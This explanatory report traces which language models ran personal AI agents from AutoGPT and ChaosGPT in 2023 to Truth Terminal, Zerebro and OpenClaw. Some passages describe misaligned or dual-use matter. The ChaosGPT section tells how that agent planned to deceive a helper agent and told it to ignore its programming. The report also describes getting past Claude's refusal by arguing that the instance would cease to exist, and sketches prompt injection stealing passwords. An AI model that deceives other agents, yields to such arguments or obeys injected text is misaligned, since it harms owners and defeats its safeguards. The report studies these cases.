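# Which AI models run hobbyist and personal AI agents

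## What does it mean to ask which model runs a personal agent?

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person by running a language model in a loop with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Since 2023 hobbyists have set up these agents on home computers and rented servers, and some post in public, handle money or answer mail while their owners sleep. The best-known recent example is OpenClaw, which appeared in November 2025. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for instructions.

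Every personal agent has two parts, a language model and a harness. On its own, the model can only take in text and produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the schedule. Well-known names such as AutoGPT, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent refer to harnesses. The programmer Simon Willison passes on the story of an OpenClaw user whose agent bought him a car by negotiating with several dealers over email. We can't tell from the name OpenClaw whose model wrote the emails, or whether it was one of the best available or a free one.

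### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw agent sends it a Telegram message asking it to move a dentist's appointment. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* divides what follows into stages. In the first stage, intake, a background process receives the message and attaches it to a running conversation. The harness then assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes about the owner and the conversation so far. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model has no access to its history or its abilities unless the harness puts them into the prompt. The harness then sends the prompt to whichever model the owner has configured.

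*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives the clearest account of the next part. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, describes the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, but OpenClaw's loop works the same way. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text equivalent to "read the calendar for Thursday". The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next output may be another tool call, such as one to email the dentist. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

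Each call resends everything that came before, so the total input grows faster than the number of calls. Model providers measure and bill this input in tokens, units of text of roughly three quarters of an English word. If the first prompt holds p tokens and every step adds k more, then n calls process np + kn(n−1)/2 tokens of input. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, the 50th prompt is 59,000 tokens long, and the model has processed 1,725,000 tokens of input in total. Caching lets the provider reuse earlier work, which according to Bolin reduces the growth in computation from quadratic to linear. He notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

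A run can also start without any message. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, did a forensic examination of an OpenClaw installation and found a file of periodic tasks and a separate list of scheduled jobs. A timer starts the periodic run, called the "heartbeat", and the model's output determines whether the agent does anything.

### The model is a setting

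An OpenClaw owner chooses the model in a configuration file and can change it with one command, given in a tutorial by the Chinese learning community Datawhale. An owner can also use several models at once. According to OpenClaw's *Models CLI*, the owner sets a primary model and a list of fallbacks, which the harness tries in order when the primary fails. Each agent and each scheduled job on the machine can have its own model, and a cheaper "utility" model can write conversation titles. Typing `/model` in a chat switches that conversation to another model. If that model becomes unreachable, the run fails visibly instead of trying the fallbacks.

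A personal agent might use three models in an ordinary day. Claude Opus answers messages in the morning. At noon the owner hits a usage limit, and the harness falls back to a cheaper model from another company. A midnight job runs on a free model. The agent keeps the same name, memory and email account throughout, so "which model runs it?" has three correct answers.

The owner's disk usually holds an exact record of which model ran the agent. Gruber and Hilgert found the model's name in the configuration and in the session index. They also found a logged event for each change of model during a conversation, and token counts and costs attached to the model's messages. Outsiders see only a post or an email, so they must rely on the owner's word or on usage figures from the companies that carry the traffic.

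In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) report a fairly clean test of whether the choice of model changes what an agent does. They connected OpenClaw to robots and ran it with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a self-hosted copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, keeping the prompts, tools and safety limits identical. Ten of the 40 tasks were provocations, such as telling the robot to go at maximum speed and ignore the safety rules, and a program logged every proposed command that broke the limits. The rate of such proposals differed by a factor of up to 4.8 between models. Among the frontier models alone (the most capable models of the day) it differed by a factor of 3.4, so a good part of the variation is unrelated to whether a model is open. These ratios come from robots and probably do not apply to agents that manage email.

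### Four ways to obtain a model

A closed model has private parameters, and outsiders can use it only through interfaces its developer controls. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute gives these definitions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An agent's owner can get access to a model in four ways.

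| Route | Kind of model | Whose computers | What the owner pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key from the developer | Closed | The developer's or a licensed host's | A price per token | `anthropic/claude-opus-4-6` |
| Subscription login | Closed | The developer's | A flat monthly fee | An existing Claude login that the harness reuses |
| Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight | A hosting company's | A price per token, or nothing on a free tier | `openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k2` |
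| Open-weight model at home | Open-weight | The owner's | Hardware and electricity | `ollama/llama3.3` |

An API key is a credential that software uses to call a model. Hosts of open-weight models issue keys too, so a key doesn't show whether the model is open-weight or closed. OpenRouter, which appears in the table's third example, passes requests to hundreds of models, including closed ones, and publishes figures on their use.

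An owner can run an agent on a subscription only if the model's developer allows it. In their guide to credentials, the OpenClaw developers write that Anthropic's staff have told them this kind of use is "allowed again", and that they will treat it as sanctioned unless Anthropic publishes a new policy. They still call an API key the most predictable choice for a machine that is always on. An owner can store several credentials and tie a specific one to a conversation, so two chats with the same model may use different accounts.

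An agent can be open source whether or not the model it runs is open. OpenClaw's code is public, but the sample configuration in its guide lists Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, which are both closed. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but publishes the code of its Codex harness, and Bolin explains that a user can point that harness at any server with a compatible interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness as model-agnostic. SpaceXAI has done much the same with its coding harness, Grok Build, according to the newsletter writer rickhigh.

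The phrase "runs locally" can mislead in a similar way. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists 31 OpenClaw-like projects, two of which run on ESP32 chips, cheap microcontrollers far too small to hold a capable language model. The harness on such a chip runs in the owner's house but relies on a model in a data centre.

### What makes a deployment incautious

Li and colleagues argue that agents of this type are insecure by default because they combine four properties in one loop: they take in untrusted content, continue tasks without first recommending them, accept third-party extensions, and have access to files and credentials. Taking in untrusted content makes prompt injection possible, in which the agent treats text in a web page or message as an instruction from its owner. This can cause an agent with access to email to send its owner's passwords to a stranger, whereas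 in a chatbot it spoils an answer.

Those properties belong to the software, but two people can run the same software very differently. A deployment is incautious when the agent has real accounts, money or a public voice, and its owner doesn't approve its steps and rarely or never looks at them. A coding agent that waits for approval before every command falls outside this definition, however capable its model is, and so does an agent in a sealed laboratory with dummy accounts.

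Whether an agent needs approval to act depends partly on its settings. Gruber and Hilgert describe a component of OpenClaw that holds risky tool calls until a person authorises them, and an option to confine shell commands to an isolated container. How closely people supervise their agents is harder to judge from outside, but the defaults allow for very little supervision. OpenClaw's default time limit for one attempt at a task is 48 hours. ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me* reports that it took only fifteen minutes to go from installation to an agent reading the user's Gmail.

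Willison reports that people buy a separate Mac Mini for OpenClaw to protect their main computer, but then connect it to their private email, which leaves the email exposed. He expects people to keep taking bigger risks until something terrible happens. By the definition just given, the separate machine makes no difference, because the agent can still use their real accounts.

### The claim that reckless users have weaker models

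One argument about AI risk is that institutions will encounter any dangerous capability first and have time to prepare. On this view, companies and governments with the most capable models take at least basic precautions, while the people who take none are private individuals using free models that trail the frontier. People would therefore delegate most boldly to weaker models.

The nearest published statement comes from a critic's essay, *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025. It recounts conversations with several leading researchers at the Constellation research centre in August 2024. Most of them worried more about losing control of models inside the laboratories than about losing control of open models, commonly because they expected the laboratories' best models to stay well ahead. The essay calls this view "Loss of Control is Mainly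 a Labs Problem" and disputes it, arguing that laboratories may not report what they find and that governments have no plan to restrict open models in time.

This view is related to the argument about reckless individuals, but narrower. It concerns who reaches a dangerous capability first and doesn't settle what hobbyists run. The critic also shares an assumption with it. The essay describes two ways a powerful system could run without precautions: a race between states or laboratories, and individuals building on open models. Neither covers a hobbyist who rents a closed frontier model and gives it access to his inbox, which OpenClaw has made easy to do.

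There is a hint that the argument may even be backwards. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) wrote about Moltbook, a social network for agents, and asked what will happen when open-weight models "get good enough that they can support agents like this". His question implies that open-weight models were not yet good enough in February 2026, and that the lively agents of that winter mostly ran on closed models. But Clark did not report a count, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models.

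Taken apart, the argument makes three claims that evidence can settle separately:

- Most incautious agents run on open-weight models.
- The incautious agents that do the most harm run on open-weight models.
- Those models are weak enough, compared with the frontier, for the difference to matter.

The first could be true and the second false if thousands of idle hobby projects run on free models while the few agents that control a lot of money or reach large audiences run on the best commercial models. A measured lag is not enough to establish the third. AISI finds that recent open models perform as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, but that gap is reassuring only if the older capability was harmless. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* similarly argues that open models belong in risk scenarios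 even if they lag.

Developers can also strengthen a weak model after its release. A commenter on the LessWrong essay points out that once a small training set appeared in February 2025, developers could cheaply turn Llama-3-405B, an open model from July 2024, into a reasoning model. Another commenter gives the best reason to care about the gap, which is that stronger models under proper control could help defend against weaker ones that nobody controls.

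### Agents, tokens, money and incidents

"Most" also depends on whether one counts agents, the tokens they process, the money their owners pay, or the incidents they cause, and these measures can give opposite results. In an invented example, nine of ten agents each use an open-weight model for one million tokens a day, at $0.30 per million. The tenth uses a closed frontier model for five million tokens a day, at $5 per million. Open-weight models then run 90% of the agents and process 64% of the tokens, but account for only about 10% of the spending. If only the tenth agent can make payments, it may well account for every financial loss.

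Each count is incomplete. Agents are hard to number because one installation can hold several, each with its own model. OpenRouter can count tokens and spending only for the traffic it carries, which excludes models run on the owner's own machine and those used through a subscription login with Anthropic or OpenAI. The first omission undercounts open-weight use, and the second undercounts closed use. Token counts also favour long tasks, because an agent that works through 50 tool calls uses more tokens than a great many agents that answer a question and stop. Incidents are closest to what people worry about, but they are counted only when somebody notices and reports them, and knowing that an incident involved OpenClaw doesn't identify the model.

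## Which models ran AutoGPT and its imitators in 2023?

AutoGPT, the first personal agent to become widely popular, ran only on OpenAI's models. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh software firm Significant Gravitas, published the code on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest model open to the public. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported in mid-April that many other developers had already made their own versions.

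To start an agent, the owner pasted an OpenAI API key into a settings file and typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. The harness put these into a prompt with a list of commands, such as searching Google, opening a web page or writing a file. The model answered in a fixed format. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) lists its parts as thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism. The answer also had to name the next command, which the harness ran before repeating the loop. On 1 April Richards announced that AutoGPT could now also write and run Python scripts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT*.

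By default, AutoGPT stopped after every step. The owner typed `y` to approve one command, `y -N` to approve the next N commands, or `n` to quit. Starting the program with `--continuous` removed these stops. The Auto-GPT README advised against this mode because the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Giving an AutoGPT agent access to real accounts was therefore incautious if the owner used continuous mode or approved commands in large batches. How many owners did either is unknown.

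### Who had GPT-4

AutoGPT's README described the project as an attempt "to make GPT-4 fully autonomous". GPT-4 was supposed to do the main work, while the cheaper GPT-3.5 summarised files. Both were closed models, and users needed a paid OpenAI account to call either.

Many of the people who downloaded AutoGPT couldn't run it on GPT-4, because OpenAI kept a waiting list for the model's API. It didn't open the API to all existing customers with a record of successful payments until 6 July 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* said that "millions of developers" had requested access since March, but gave no figure for how many the company had already let in. A ChatGPT Plus subscription let hobbyists chat with GPT-4 in a browser, but didn't include the API access they needed to run an agent on it. In *I'm getting error gpt-4-0613 does not exist. I'm confused*, a thread on OpenAI's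 forum, one developer had been waiting for months, and another explained that Plus payments didn't count towards API access.

AutoGPT's README offered a "GPT3.5 ONLY Mode" for people without GPT-4 access, and one of its sample commands combined that mode with continuous running. According to the release notes for version 0.4.4, which came out just after OpenAI opened access to GPT-4 in July, the main model "defaults to GPT-4 once again". So for some period before that release, users who kept the default settings got GPT-3.5.

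There is no count of users by model. GPT-3.5 probably ran more AutoGPT installations than GPT-4 did before July, given the long waiting list for GPT-4, the change of default and the difference in price. AutoGPT ran on GPT-4, a frontier model, in the demonstrations and for owners whom OpenAI had admitted early. Most other owners used GPT-3.5, which was weaker but also a closed OpenAI model.

### What fifty steps cost

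In a hypothetical run, an agent takes 50 steps, and at each step the model reads a 6,000-token prompt and writes 500 tokens. The prompt stays the same length because GPT-4's standard version could handle only about 8,000 tokens at once, so the harness had to drop or summarise older material. OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 prompt tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 completion tokens for GPT-4, and $0.002 per 1,000 tokens of either kind for GPT-3.5.

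| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 prompt tokens | $9.00 | $0.60 |
| 25,000 completion tokens | $1.50 | $0.05 |
| Whole run | $10.50 | $0.65 |

The GPT-3.5 column is slightly unrealistic because in spring 2023 that model could handle only about 4,000 tokens, including both prompt and answer, so a 6,000-token prompt would not have fit. An owner who cut the prompt to 3,500 tokens would have paid about $0.40, but the agent would have had less of its own history to work from.

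Ten dollars is a lot for a hobby project that may fail, and in continuous mode the agent could keep running past step 50. The README called AutoGPT "quite expensive to run" and told owners to set spending limits on their API keys. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these agents was accidentally running up large charges.

Researchers also economised. *MLAgentBench* (2023), a test of agents on machine-learning experiments, allowed most models 50 actions per run but stopped GPT-4 at 30 because of the cost. Price pushed owners towards the weaker model, as it still does in 2026.

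### BabyAGI

People usually count BabyAGI among AutoGPT's imitators, although its first version is two days older. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built it after noticing people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" and wondering whether GPT-4 could run a whole company. He described the prototype on Twitter, and a friend came up with the name.

The program cycled through three prompts, which a page of notes titled *BabyAGI* reproduces. One had the model carry out the first task on a list, another had it create new tasks based on the result, and the last had it put the list in order. The original script gave the model no tools, so if the task was to email ten customers, the model only wrote text about doing so. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular library for linking model calls, describes the agent as one that can "pretend to execute tasks". Other developers soon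 built versions that could act on the internet.

Nakajima announced the project as a GPT-4 agent, and Kahn described it that way. But E2B's *A simple framework for managing tasks using AI*, a catalogue entry for the pared-down script Nakajima released, lists the default model as "GPT3-turbo", evidently GPT-3.5 Turbo. As with AutoGPT, the publicity was about GPT-4, but the settings allowed for people without access to it.

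### ChaosGPT

On 5 April, within a week of AutoGPT's release, an anonymous user posted a video of a modified AutoGPT called ChaosGPT. The user had given it five goals: wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. It ran in continuous mode. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it could browse the web, read and save files, execute code and give instructions to other GPT agents. It also had a Twitter account.

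Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) described the video step by step. ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It started a helper agent on GPT-3.5 for more research, but the helper answered that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT then generated a plan to deceive the helper and an instruction to ignore its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google. It also posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

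It is unclear which model ran ChaosGPT. The Decoder names GPT-3.5. NDTV names GPT-4, but it also wrongly calls ChaosGPT a modified version of OpenAI's chatbot. The video's description, as Know Your Meme records it, mentions only OpenAI's official API. The helper may have caused some of the confusion, since a GPT-3.5 helper could have worked with either model in the main loop. The evidence slightly favors GPT-3.5. Both models were closed, and OpenAI could have revoked the API key at any time.

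### Local models and free proxies

Some users tried to do without OpenAI. On 11 April 2023 a developer with the username rhohndorf started a version of AutoGPT for open-weight models running on the owner's computer. The candidates were LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers in February, and models that others had built by training it further, such as Vicuna. rhohndorf (2023) reports in *Auto-Llama-cpp* that the agent occasionally worked, which the developer found "quite magical", but that it was very slow and its context was too small. The model's answer usually wasn't valid JSON, the strict text format from which the harness reads the next command. Vicuna did much better than the original LLaMA, but it began every answer with a stray label marking the assistant's turn. Smaller models had trouble understanding the request at all.

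These faults were tolerable in a chatbot but not in an agent, because a person can ignore a stray label, while a program that expects JSON stops or has to prompt the model again. The chance of a failure also grows with each step. If a model gets the format right 90% of the time and the harness has no way to recover, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. At 99% it is about 61%. A harness can prompt the model again, but rhohndorf noted that the few seconds a chatbot user will tolerate became minutes when the agent kept prompting itself.

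Limited context was as serious a problem. The first LLaMA models could handle about 2,000 tokens, a third of the prompt in the cost example. One solution was to shrink the harness. Packt's *Writing mini-Auto-GPT* describes a cut-down version of AutoGPT that works within 4,000 tokens so that a local model can run it.

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in June 2023. They built AutoGPT-style agents and tested them on two kinds of simulated task. In WebShop, the agents received 50 shopping requests and had to buy a product that exactly matched each description, including options and price. In ALFWorld, they had to do household chores in 134 text games. The column of wrong purchases is total purchases minus successful ones.

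| Model | Kind | Shopping: right product | Shopping: wrong product | Household tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | 24% | 44% | 48.5% |
| Claude | Closed | 14% | 82% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 12% | 74% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | Open-weight | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vicuna scored zero in the shopping test because it couldn't produce answers in the required format, so its score doesn't measure how well it could shop. OpenAI's models had milder formatting problems. Significant Gravitas' *Releases* lists repeated fixes for JSON errors through the summer. When OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in November 2023, it advertised a JSON mode and a 38% improvement on formatting tasks.

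Other users wanted to use OpenAI's models without paying. The GPT4Free project relayed requests through websites that had their own access to GPT-4. In *AutoGPT and GPT4Free*, a discussion on GitHub, users asked how to connect the two, and one wrote that many people couldn't afford to pay. Another replied that it was impossible, since AutoGPT called OpenAI's API and only OpenAI could issue valid keys. Others proposed workarounds, mostly extra software that would imitate OpenAI's interface. AutoGPT version 0.4.1 made this easier by letting owners change the address to which it sent requests.

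Another clone, Free-Auto-GPT, did not need a paid API key. In June 2023 its developer warned on the project's *Issues* page that the "new chatgpt api is unstable". An unreliable connection is a serious problem for an agent that needs dozens of calls in a row. The agent's owner also couldn't be sure which model was answering, so these agents are the hardest of the period to match to a model.

Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn in April that free open-source models as capable as GPT-4 might run such agents in the future. In 2023, hobbyists who wanted an agent to act unsupervised paid to use a closed model, and those with access used the best one on the market within weeks of its release. People with good reason to prefer a free model tried open-weight ones, but the agent loop kept breaking. The claim that reckless individuals use open models was therefore wrong that year.

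### Why so little happened

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* attributed ChaosGPT's failure to a lack of both intelligence and means. Both explanations have some merit. Even GPT-4 failed at three quarters of the shopping requests, and the newsletter described agents of this kind as struggling with long-term planning and repeating their own mistakes. Any project that needed dozens of correct steps was likely to fail early, whatever its goal. ChaosGPT also had only a search engine, a file folder and an obscure Twitter account, which would have limited even a far more capable model.

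However, the agents' weakness did not make them safe at every task. In the shopping test, GPT-3.5 bought the wrong product in 74% of cases and GPT-4 in 44%, a gap partly explained by GPT-4 more often buying nothing. Yang and colleagues point out that a real customer might prefer an agent that holds off buying. The test was small, and no one lost money because the shop was simulated. With a real credit card, an owner who had fallen back on GPT-3.5 could have expected more unwanted purchases than one using GPT-4.

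## Which models ran the crypto social-media agents of 2024 and 2025?

Truth Terminal, the best known of the AI agents that promoted cryptocurrencies on social media in 2024, ran on an open-weight model. Its creator trained it on conversations with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, however, so there is some truth in the common assumption that the best closed models of the day produced these accounts' fluent and peculiar posts.

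### The Infinite Backrooms

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand designer, launched Infinite Backrooms, a website that hosted an endless conversation between two copies of Claude 3 Opus. A script passed each copy's output to the other. The online magazine Pirate Wires, which profiled Ayrey in 2025, reports that he steered one copy towards self-awareness and consciousness and had the other imitate a computer. The site collected about 9,000 conversations, and Ayrey told the magazine that about a third of them drifted to ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism.

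*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) describes using an imitation computer to get Claude out of its usual role as a helpful assistant. Shanahan typed commands for an imaginary machine with godlike powers, and Claude made up plausible output. The conversation lasted 38 turns and 14,000 words. Claude refused to continue when the conversation reached total annihilation. Shanahan got past the refusal by arguing that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so there would be no consequences. A closed model could therefore produce such material, but only with patient prompting, and the effect ended with the conversation.

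In one Backrooms conversation, the two copies of Claude invented a religion based on "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early internet. Ayrey found the idea memorable enough to write a paper about it, with Claude Opus as co-author.

### Training an open model on a closed model's output

Ayrey then fine-tuned a model of his own, which means he trained a finished model further on a smaller set of new text. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If training raises that probability from 0.001 to 0.2, the loss falls from 6.9 to 1.6. Over millions of tokens, the model's style and most frequent subjects move towards those of the new text, while most of its earlier knowledge remains.

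The new text can be the output of another model. In July 2024, Willison wrote in *Introducing Llama 3.1* that using models to improve other models had been a crucial technique for over a year. Someone doing this needs only transcripts from the first model but must be able to change the second model's parameters. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the fine-tuned model on their own computers and can reject the training data, so anyone who wants full control has to start from open weights.

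Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, identifies Ayrey's starting point as "Llama 70b", an open-weight Meta model with 70 billion parameters. The same model is given in the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Ayrey told the interviewer that the training data came to "maybe 500 megabytes", which is about 125 million tokens at four bytes per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times as many.

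Accounts differ on whose words were in the training data. Shanahan and Singler describe material from conversations between copies of Claude, whereas Lazar describes Ayrey's conversations with Claude. According to Pirate Wires, Ayrey wanted an imitation of himself that could talk to Claude forever, but a mistake in his code filled the data with moments when he had made Claude refuse, which produced a crude, attention-seeking version of him.

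These accounts are compatible if the data contained both kinds of conversation. Truth Terminal's religion came from Claude, but much of its manner probably came from Ayrey. Ayrey changed Claude's behaviour with prompts, not by retraining it, although CIP and Lazar refer to a "modified" or "liberated" Claude. The model he retrained was Llama, so Anthropic had no way to shut the bot down.

### Llama 3 or Llama 3.1?

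Several later accounts say that Truth Terminal ran on Llama 3.1, but it can't have done so in its first weeks, because Meta didn't release that model until 23 July 2024. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* dates the bot's first post on X to 17 June. Pirate Wires puts both the training and the X account in July, but the bot was running by 8 July, when the investor Marc Andreessen was already discussing money with it.

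The first model was most likely Llama 3 70B or a variant of it. Epoch AI's *Llama 3-70B* dates that model's release to 18 April 2024, two months before the first post. Meta's previous generation, released in July 2023, also included a 70-billion-parameter model, but Ayrey would have had little reason to choose it by then.

The anonymous guide *how to enter the backrooms without losing your mind* covers a public chat site descended from Ayrey's experiments. It traces the site's models to Hermes 2 Theta, a version of Llama 3. According to Epoch AI's *Hermes 2 Theta Llama-3 70B*, the 70-billion-parameter version came out on 20 June, three days after Truth Terminal's first post. It therefore could not have written that post unless Ayrey had early access, though it could have been used in the exchange with Andreessen. The guide is weak evidence, and it describes a different service from Truth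 Terminal.

Ayrey may have moved the bot to Llama 3.1 later, which would explain the reports that name that model. The posts that made the bot rich in October would then have come from Llama 3.1. This order is an inference from release dates, and Ayrey is not known to have confirmed it.

Either way, the bot ran on a strong model. Llama 3 70B scores 121 on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and ranked fifth of the 50 models Epoch tracked when it came out. The Anthropic model in the same comparison, evidently Claude 3 Opus, scores 126.

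### The $50,000 and the token

On 8 July 2024 Andreessen responded "FREE @truth_terminal" to Ayrey's post about what Truth Terminal would do with $5 million, and a public negotiation followed. The bot posted requests for money for a new processor, "AI tunings" and financial security. It also posted that it would keep making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about goatse. Andreessen agreed to a single grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

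The bigger sum came from a memecoin, a cryptocurrency whose price depends on the popularity of a joke. In October Truth Terminal posted about a new species called "Goatseus Maximus". An anonymous user of pump.fun, a website where anyone can issue such coins, then created one with that name and the ticker GOAT. Ayrey denied that the coin was his. Lazar reports that an X user asked the bot for a wallet address to send it some of the coins, and that it gave one. Truth Terminal then endorsed the coin, and its price rose sharply.

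The bot's wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT, worth $1 million once the price reached $0.52. The price then plunged because somebody took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts. Buyers evidently cared whether the author was a machine. The price recovered, and by 25 October the total value of all GOAT coins had peaked at almost $900 million. Pirate Wires gives a peak of $1.3 billion.

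Truth Terminal became rich from a grant and donated coins, not from trading, and the model contributed only by posting. Lazar points out that people who tried to trick the bot into sending them money were wasting their time, because it could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey also had a financial stake, since he reported holding 1.25 million GOAT, worth over $800,000 at the time.

### How much Ayrey approved by hand

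Ayrey wrote in July 2024 that "there's no unsupervised posting yet". In October, according to Lazar, the bot could post freely, except that Ayrey removed racist material and chose which posts it replied to. Ayrey described closer involvement to CIP, saying that he generated several continuations of a text, selected the promising ones and continued from there. In 2025 he was still holding back some of the output.

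Truth Terminal falls outside the definition of an incautious deployment, despite its large audience and fortune, because its owner, Ayrey, read much of what it produced and controlled the money. His supervision had gaps, however. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal once posted about a coin because another account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with crypto accounts.

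### Zerebro

Zerebro, a social-media agent that Jeffy Yu developed and presented in October 2024, had much more freedom. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, 2024) describes how it posted on X, Telegram and the social network Warpcast, and made and sold digital artworks. The only check on its posts that Yu mentions is an automatic assessment of their tone against the platforms' rules.

Yu also gave Zerebro a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance and had it launch its own coin. Through a program called Self-Operating Computer, a model used the pump.fun website's ordinary screen interface to enter the coin's name, symbol and supply and submit the transaction. Zerebro then promoted the coin, which reached a total value of $13 million. Yu credits the agent's memes for this, but reports no evidence that separates their effect from that of the craze GOAT had started that month.

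Yu gives GPT-4o-mini, then OpenAI's small, cheap model, as an example of a model used for planning and routine decisions. Another OpenAI model turned past conversations into embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find texts with similar meanings, and these served as the agent's memory. Yu cites a version of the screen-operating program that used GPT-4o, so one of the best closed models available probably carried out the coin launch.

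The model behind Zerebro is harder to identify. Yu says he fine-tuned the agent on "schizophrenic responses" and on conversations copied from the Infinite Backrooms, but he doesn't name the model he started from. It could have been an open-weight model or an OpenAI model fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Either way, Zerebro was a second agent trained partly on Claude's output.

The developer is the only source for all of this, and the paper is a rough draft that lists an OpenAI model as co-author. Its sample code sets up a memory for embeddings of 768 numbers, but the OpenAI embedding model it names produces 1,536. The sample would fail as printed, so it probably isn't the code that ran Zerebro.

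### ElizaOS and the rest of the boom

Many other developers built their agents with ElizaOS, an open-source harness for social media and cryptocurrency. An agent's owner describes it in a "character file", which sets its personality, the style of its posts and the company or model family that supplies the text (Gao, Walters and colleagues, *Eliza*, 2025). The options included OpenAI, Anthropic, Llama and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Add-ons let the agent place buy and sell orders or issue coins.

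The earliest versions of elizaOS seem to have been set up for an open-weight model, a variant of Llama 3.1 from Nous Research, with OpenAI as an alternative and Claude available for harder questions. An early README gives instructions for running Llama and names two agents that used the harness, DegenSpartanAI and MarcAIndreessen, but this doesn't mean that those two ran on Llama. The sample code in Gao and colleagues' paper selects Anthropic, while an example agent from Livepeer, a network that rents out graphics processors, uses a small Llama model. These examples show which models the software supported, but little about which ones people chose.

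An agent's published character file can mislead readers about which model it runs. According to the elizaOS documentation, newer versions ignore the line naming the model provider because owners now choose models through plugins. An old file may still name OpenAI after the owner has switched providers. An agent may also need a second model. Anthropic's plugin handles text but not embeddings, so an owner who picks Claude has to get embeddings from another company or a local model.

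| Agent | Date | Model | Open or closed | Posting and money | Human approval | Evidence for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | June 2024 | Fine-tuned Llama 70B, probably Llama 3 at first | Open-weight | Posted on X; could not move money | Ayrey filtered posts and chose replies | Stated by its maker; version inferred |
| Zerebro | October 2024 | GPT-4o-mini for decisions, probably GPT-4o for the coin launch; model behind the voice unknown | Closed, apart from the unknown part | Posted on three networks; had a wallet and launched a coin | None described | Stated by its maker |
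| DegenSpartanAI and MarcAIndreessen | 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Had X accounts | Unknown | Harness documented, model unknown |
| Other ElizaOS agents | 2024 onwards | Chosen by the owner | Either | Could post, trade and issue coins | Optional | Options documented |

The table leaves out aixbt, an account that posted market commentary, and Freysa, a game in which players paid to try to talk an agent into releasing its prize money. We have not checked which models they used, or which models ran the agents built with GAME, the Virtuals platform's harness. Gao and colleagues class GAME as open source and Virtuals as closed, but those labels describe the software and don't identify the models.

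On this evidence, the common view is wrong about Truth Terminal, the most famous agent, and largely right about Zerebro, the one that handled money. The difference may be that Truth Terminal only had to produce text, whereas Zerebro had to complete a form and a payment without mistakes. Although two agents are too few to establish a pattern, this explanation would fit what happened in 2023, when open-weight models could chat passably but kept failing in AutoGPT's loop.

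### Why open weights suited a posting bot

The main attraction of fine-tuning was control over the persona. A prompt can give a closed model an odd character, but the harness must resend it with every call, and the model's original training still weakens its effect. Fine-tuning stores the character in the parameters. Ayrey's bot posted sexual jokes and promoted an obscene religion for months without the coaxing Shanahan had used with Claude. Yu similarly argues that fine-tuning can produce the creative effect of a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its restrictions) without needing the prompt each time.

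Posting is also easier for a model than most agent work, because a post needs one good output instead of dozens of correct steps in a row. A strange post does little harm to an account that people follow for its strangeness. Ayrey also chose which outputs to post, so his followers never saw the rest. If only one output in ten is worth posting, generating ten gives a 65% chance of getting at least one that is good enough.

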